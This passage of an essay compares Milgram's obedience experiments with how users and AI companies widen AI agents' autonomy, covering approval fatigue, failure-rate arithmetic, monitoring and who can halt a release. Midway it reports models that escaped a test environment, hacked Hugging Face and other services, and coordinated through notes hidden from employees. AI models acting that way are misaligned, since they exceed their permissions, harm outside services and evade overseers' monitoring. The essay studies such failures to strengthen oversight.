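None of these experiments compares gradual with sudden increases in autonomy. Yan mixed the unnecessary actions with the necessary ones instead of making them steadily more serious, and Chiatti and colleagues offered the same three choices in every round. The usage data show that people grant more autonomy over time, but they don't show whether people would have refused the same amount if an agent had asked for it all at once.

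### Taking instructions from a robot

The Polish experiment mentioned above tested whether people would obey a humanoid robot. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński found very high obedience whether the robot or a professor gave the instructions, but with only 20 people in each group, they could have missed a large difference. If two people had refused the professor, for example, at least nine would have had to refuse the robot for Fisher's exact test to give a significant result. Still, the study suggests that many people will give shocks when a robot tells them to.

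The robot experiment does not show how readily people would let a robot act without supervision, because the robot told participants what to do and they had to defy it to stop. A coding agent asks for permission, which the user can refuse with a click. The participants may also have been obeying the university that put the robot in charge, rather than the robot. An experiment on authorisation would need to have the robot ask for a wider role and measure how many people agreed.

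### Telling the explanations apart

Most of the studies report how often people approve requests, but not how often they approve harmful ones. If people approved more harmless requests over time but still caught the harmful ones, they would have learned when to trust the agent, whereas approving more of both would probably mean they were reading less carefully. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command checks whether people catch a harmful request, but only once per person. Repeating it occasionally with the same users over several months would show whether individuals change and whether the cautious ones leave.

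To separate trust, fatigue and commitment, researchers could change what happens after a user has approved, say, 100 harmless requests.

| What happens before the next request | If trust had raised approval | If fatigue had raised it | If commitment had raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user takes a day off | It stays high | It falls | It stays high |
| A rested colleague reads the full record and takes over | It stays high | It falls | It falls |
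| The agent makes an obvious mistake | It falls | It changes little | It falls less, especially if the user had approved the mistake |

The colleague is the best test of trust, because he has the same evidence about the agent but has not answered any requests. The day off is less reliable, because clicking "approve" may have become a habit that a rest does not break.

An experiment on small steps would need two groups that had seen the agent do the same work equally well. Researchers would ask one group to widen the agent's permissions in five stages and the other to grant them all at once. This would be much easier to run than the missing experiment on Milgram's steps, because the agent could work in a simulation and nobody would have to believe they were hurting someone. A sample about the size of Anthropic's would be large enough to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference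 of nine percentage points, if around half of the people who received the single request agreed to it.

Anthropic may already have data for a rougher comparison. On 14 August 2026 it made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. People who joined after that date started with an agent that had much more autonomy, while many earlier users had increased its autonomy gradually. Anthropic could compare how often the two groups interrupt the agent or return to manual approval after the same number of sessions. The comparison would be imperfect because later users may differ from earlier ones in other ways, and because under the new default an automated reviewer checks actions that earlier users on full automatic approval had left unchecked.

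## Which features of the experiment carry over to approving AI autonomy?

A user who widens a coding agent's permissions agrees to slightly more than before, as Milgram's teachers did at every switch. A company that releases a model somewhat more capable than its last one does the same. The three situations differ in most other respects.

| Feature | Milgram's teacher | User of an AI agent | Company deciding on a release |
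|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the next step | The experimenter's rule: one switch higher after each error | The user, though the agent's maker chooses the default | Executives, with an eye on competitors |
| Time to think | Seconds | As long as the user likes, but every request interrupts the work | Usually weeks or months |
| Chance to consult others | Only the experimenter | Colleagues | Staff, outside testers, the board |
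| Who bears the harm | The learner, who protests aloud | Often the user, sometimes people who don't know about the agent | Customers and strangers, who may not know that the model exists |
| Undoing a step | Impossible | Easy for a permission, harder for a deleted file or a sent email | Possible for access to a model on the company's own computers, not for harm already done |
| Authority | The experimenter | The user, or an employer | Executives, then the board and the government |
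| Stopping | Means defying a man in the same room | Takes a click | Easy for executives, but an employee has to confront them |

The user is much freer than the teacher. Nobody sits beside him repeating that he must go on, and he can refuse without explaining himself. If Milgram's teachers continued mainly because they dreaded a clash with the experimenter, the user doesn't face most of the pressure that kept them going. Some of that pressure returns at work, where a programmer who goes back to approving every action may have to tell a manager why the job is taking longer.

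But the user also gets fewer signals to stop than Milgram's participants did. Refusals in Milgram's laboratory clustered where the learner did something new, such as demanding to be let out. When an agent sends a private document to the wrong person, nobody protests at the time, and the owner may not find out for weeks, if ever.

Milgram's teacher both had the doubts and made the decision, but in a company these roles often fall to different people. Most employees contribute something to a release, such as test results or software, and leave the final decision to others. Milgram's closest condition is the one in which someone else pressed the switch and nearly every participant stayed to the end. That was a single condition with an experimenter in the room, so the rate doesn't transfer to an office. But the result suggests that people with doubts may still not refuse when someone else performs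 the decisive act.

Companies can undo more of their decisions than the teacher could. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government withdrew the order on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall it this way.

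### What a good record can justify

The largest difference is in what a person can learn about the next step from one taken without disaster. By 150 volts in Experiment 5, the teacher knew that the learner was in pain and wanted to leave. The fact that the learner survived that shock didn't make it more acceptable to give him a stronger one. The experimenter's calm was, at most, poor evidence that nobody was in danger. A user of an AI agent, by contrast, is unsure how often the agent fails, which can be measured from its record.

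Suppose an agent has completed 300 comparable tasks without a failure. If it failed on 1% of such tasks, independently each time, the chance of a clean run that long would be

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049

If an AI had a 1% chance of failing each task, the chance of 300 clean tasks in a row would be just under 5%. After 300 clean tasks, the user can therefore put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. After *n* clean tasks, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. The user therefore has good reason to approve the 301st task of the same kind with less scrutiny than the first.

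The inference fails when an increase in autonomy changes the kind of task. Suppose the 300 tasks were edits to a test copy of some software, and the user now lets the agent alter the live customer database. He has no record of the agent doing that work. If ten of the 300 tasks had involved the live database, those ten alone would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. A failure could also do more harm, since he can throw away a damaged test copy but may not be able to restore his customers' data.

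A clean record on short tasks may not carry over to longer ones, even if each action stays the same. After 300 actions without a failure, the failure rate could plausibly still be as high as about 1% per action. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 actions per run would make at least one mistake in 63% of its runs, because 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63.

Removing the approval step changes the kind of task. While the user approved every action, the results depended on both the agent's proposals and his checks. If the agent proposed a harmful action in 5% of 300 tasks and he caught them all, every task would have ended well. Once he stops checking, though, he should expect about 15 failures in the next 300. He can avoid overestimating the agent's reliability by counting every proposal he rejected as a failure.

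He can also count only the failures he notices. If he would detect only one in ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% after 300 tasks without a detected failure. OpenAI made this kind of mistake in 2026. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. As OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The lack of detected problems in those months was therefore not evidence of good behaviour.

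When permissions increase gradually, the agent has a shorter record at each level. Suppose a user widens an agent's permissions after every ten clean tasks. After 30 such stages the agent has 300 successes, the same total as before, but only the last ten were at the current level. Those ten alone are again compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Successes at neighbouring levels also count as evidence, but how much depends on how similar the levels are, which the user has to judge. Baker, the hypothetical teacher who compared each request only with the last, would never notice this problem.

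A company has to consider much rarer failures. If people give a model 100 million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 100 failures a day. Ruling out a rate that high by counting would take about three million comparable tasks without a failure. Models also change faster than evidence about them can be gathered. When Anthropic (2026) explained the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, it mentioned an extensive laboratory trial on biological risks. Such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

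### Why the analogy may still hold

A defender of the analogy can accept this arithmetic and reply that people seldom do it. They may widen an agent's permissions because the last increase went well, without asking what kind of task that increase covered. If so, they have a justification available but aren't using it, and four features of Milgram's laboratory could help explain why.

One feature that carries over is the lack of a natural breakpoint. Steps in AI capability are even harder to tell apart than Milgram's 30 numbered switches. Anthropic hoped to create breakpoints by naming capability levels in advance, each of which would require stricter safeguards, but it found the levels "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high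 either. In February 2026 Anthropic also reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

Automation inside a company can increase without reaching an obvious point for deciding whether to continue. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A share like that can rise one or two percentage points at a time.

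Both settings also involve commitment to a valued project. Milgram's experimenter could offer only a study of memory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field because he expected AI to speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. According to the engaged followership account, people who believe in such a goal should be more willing to continue despite their doubts. But that account has weak experimental support, and people who care about the goal may also be the first to object when they think the project endangers it.

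The last two features are that checks weaken while the visible procedure continues, and that the person in charge stays silent. In the tapes of Milgram's sessions, teachers who went to the end often skipped parts of the memory test, and the experimenter rarely corrected them. The humanities scholar Hollis Robbins has applied these findings to AI in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*.

### Robbins on checks that lapse unnoticed

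The teacher had to announce each voltage aloud. Milgram said this reminded teachers that the shocks were getting stronger, and those who obeyed to the end skipped the announcement more often than those who refused. Robbins concludes from this that the obedient teachers had "stopped telling themselves what they were doing". Each time a teacher skipped a step and the experimenter said nothing, the teacher learned that the step didn't matter.

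Robbins argues that a tired user of an AI system can slide in a similar way. Someone who types three words after twelve hours of work and copies the result unread gets as polished a reply as someone who gives careful instructions and checks the answer against sources. The exchange gives the tired user no sign that the checking has stopped. Robbins therefore sees the typical danger as a gradual loss of the conditions that made it reasonable to rely on the system, with nobody there to point it out.

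A person may approve the same kind of action all month, with no increase in the agent's permissions, and still grant it more autonomy by reading less before each approval. Users can watch for this change, but they would miss it if they tracked only the permission settings. This is a better use of Milgram's experiments than the usual warning about obedience, because the comparison doesn't need an authority who gives orders.

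The parallel is weaker for silence. The experimenter's silence mattered because he was running the study and had told teachers to follow the procedure exactly. An AI system has no such standing with its user, so the user is less likely to take its failure to complain as permission. A manager who sees that nobody reads the agent's changes and says nothing is much closer to the experimenter. Robbins also changes the roles partway through. In the passage about tired users, the user is the teacher, but later the AI agent becomes the instrument that carries out someone else's will, which makes the user the experimenter. Whether people stop checking and whether an AI system follows its instructions are separate questions, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

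Some of the factual claims in Robbins's essay are too strong. Robbins writes that AI systems never push back, but coding agents stop to ask for permission many times a day. Robbins also repeats the claim that no participant continued after the fourth prod, but Gibson found two who did. Session length may explain part of the gap in violations between obedient teachers and the rest. A conversation analyst who read the essay mentions stress as a possible cause of the violations. If stress is the cause, the finding is less relevant to a user who is merely bored.

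Milgram's findings may not be needed to explain why people's checks on AI lapse. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* attributes the lapse to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Automation bias can occur without escalating steps or an authority. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could hold an AI's permissions constant and see whether people's checks still weaken. If they do, that would suggest automation bias rather than an effect of small steps.

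Other writers draw different lessons from Milgram. Ghost Mail's *The problem with obedience* (2026) retells the experiments as a story of blind obedience that matters "more than ever in the age of AI". *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts AI models in the teacher's role. It compares their behaviour to the gradual erosion of ethical limits in people, and suggests that models might continue a pattern just because they have begun it. This hypothesis about how AI systems behave under pressure may matter to someone deciding how much autonomy to grant, but it is not evidence about how that person decides.

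### Doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI

An organisational case shows where the comparison works and where it fails. On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described debates inside the two companies, based on what more than two dozen people had told Axios. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had become very difficult to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

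An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if it lost out by doing so. Anthropic had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

Six days later, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's latest model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any particular incident. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. There is no sign that the Axios story caused these decisions.

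Anonymous sources make it hard to judge how many employees have doubts, but a public statement from July gives a rough idea of how many would put their names to a related worry. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the statement as a request for the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. An early count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff and 3.3% of OpenAI's, using staff numbers from LinkedIn. Signing did not mean calling any model unsafe, and employees could share the doubts without signing.

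The companies could interrupt the escalation, and they found several options between continuing and refusing. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, kept its largest planned run on hold and let smaller ones continue. It then added monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

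A pause can also make the next step acceptable. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build. So to assess a six-week delay, we need to know what finding, if any, would prevent training from starting in the seventh week. If no finding could, the delay only postpones the same sequence of steps.

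Mills reports that staff were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. That would protect the public from some misuse, but it would remove one of the few breakpoints a company has. A release has a date, and outsiders can test the model and complain, whereas internal use can expand one team at a time.

### Who could demand a stop?

The learner had the clearest right to object in Milgram's laboratory, but the people whom an unreleased model might harm usually can't object, because they don't know it exists. Hugging Face could object only after the hack, when its chief executive told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

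Employees who object are closer to the fellow teachers whose walkout led most of Milgram's participants to stop. But those teachers refused openly and in the same room, while an anonymous source who keeps working gives colleagues no refusal to follow. Even an open refusal made little difference in Burger's study, where it was quiet and came early. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy that protects staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and lets them make informal inquiries. This helps someone who thinks the company has broken its rules, but it is less clear that it helps someone who thinks the company is following its rules and the model is still unsafe.

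Formal oversight bodies have different powers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The advisers can object but can't stop a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Such a review can give reasons to stop, but someone else has to act on them.

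An alert from a monitoring system can serve as a demand to stop if the company has agreed beforehand how it must respond. OpenAI's new procedure pages its safety, security and research teams when the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. Anyone who wants to continue therefore has to supply evidence that the alarm is false, whereas in Milgram's laboratory uncertainty always led to the next shock.

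The government can overrule everyone at Anthropic, as it did in June. The company complied but disputed the grounds, saying that the government's letter gave no specifics and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The company supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so outsiders can't easily tell whether it was justified. Later that month, the government also asked OpenAI to stagger a release and approve customers one by one (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026).

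### Practical suggestions and their support

**An increase in autonomy is best judged by the kind of task it allows.** The reason is arithmetic and doesn't depend on any interpretation of Milgram. A user can keep separate counts for reading files, changing them, spending money and contacting other people, and start again at zero when the agent moves from one to another. It is hard to decide which tasks are comparable, and people who want to continue will tend to define the categories broadly.

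**Someone outside the project should have the power to stop it.** Almost every teacher stopped when two experimenters disagreed, though this was one small condition and one of the experimenters was telling the teacher to stop. Amodei proposes evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" who would assess safety independently. Milgram's result gives more support to evaluators who can halt the work than to those who can only report on it.

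**Limits should be set in advance and be hard for the decision-maker to waive.** The evidence for setting them in advance is mixed. OpenAI's framework required it to slow down if a model reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. When the company couldn't rule that out for Astra, a model it had not yet released, it paused the work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. So a limit set in advance affected a real decision, even without proof that the model had crossed it.

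Anthropic's experience suggests the opposite. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the company's old policy included a commitment to pause. The February 2026 version dropped it, on the grounds that the world might be less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. This may be right, but the same argument would apply at every later threshold. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another LessWrong post, one participant recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company in advance. By July 2026 the company had reached version 3.4, according to its policy page, though several revisions were minor and one strengthened outside review.

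In Milgram's Experiment 9, the experimenter ignored the learner's condition for taking part. This suggests why the second half of the advice matters, since a limit that the person in charge can set aside may do little. Shared limits would remove the excuse that competitors are continuing. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity would give companies a number to agree on, but it doesn't measure danger. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders also endorse limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

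Setting limits in advance may not be enough to protect individual users. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote permission rules beforehand approved the largest share of requests that went beyond the task. A short list of actions the agent may never take, such as deleting backups, is probably safer than a long list that includes "ask me", because the short list doesn't rely on the user's attention later.

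**A pause should be the default when doubt remains.** If people continue because they dread having to justify a refusal, this should help, because the person who wants to continue would have to justify that instead. OpenAI has adopted such a rule for serious alerts but has not reported how often teams pause or how often they clear an alarm too quickly. The psychological support is indirect, because Milgram never changed only the default.

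An organisation can test whether its approval checks still work by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and recording who approves it. In Anthropic's test of this kind, most people missed the imitation. That supports using the method to measure attention, but nobody has shown that it improves attention, and users who learn to spot the imitations may still miss dangerous requests that are real.

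**Before agreeing to a large increase in autonomy, an approver can wait and ask whether it would have been acceptable as a first request.** The wait is based on Burger's guess that more teachers would have stopped if they had taken a few minutes to think. The question makes a person judge the level of autonomy as well as the size of the increase, as Adams did. It takes almost no effort, but it has the least evidence behind it, since the Polish experiments did not show that people refuse more often when they skip the small steps. A good record can also be a legitimate reason to accept now what would have been reckless at the start, so someone who answers "no" still has to check whether the record covers the new kind of task.
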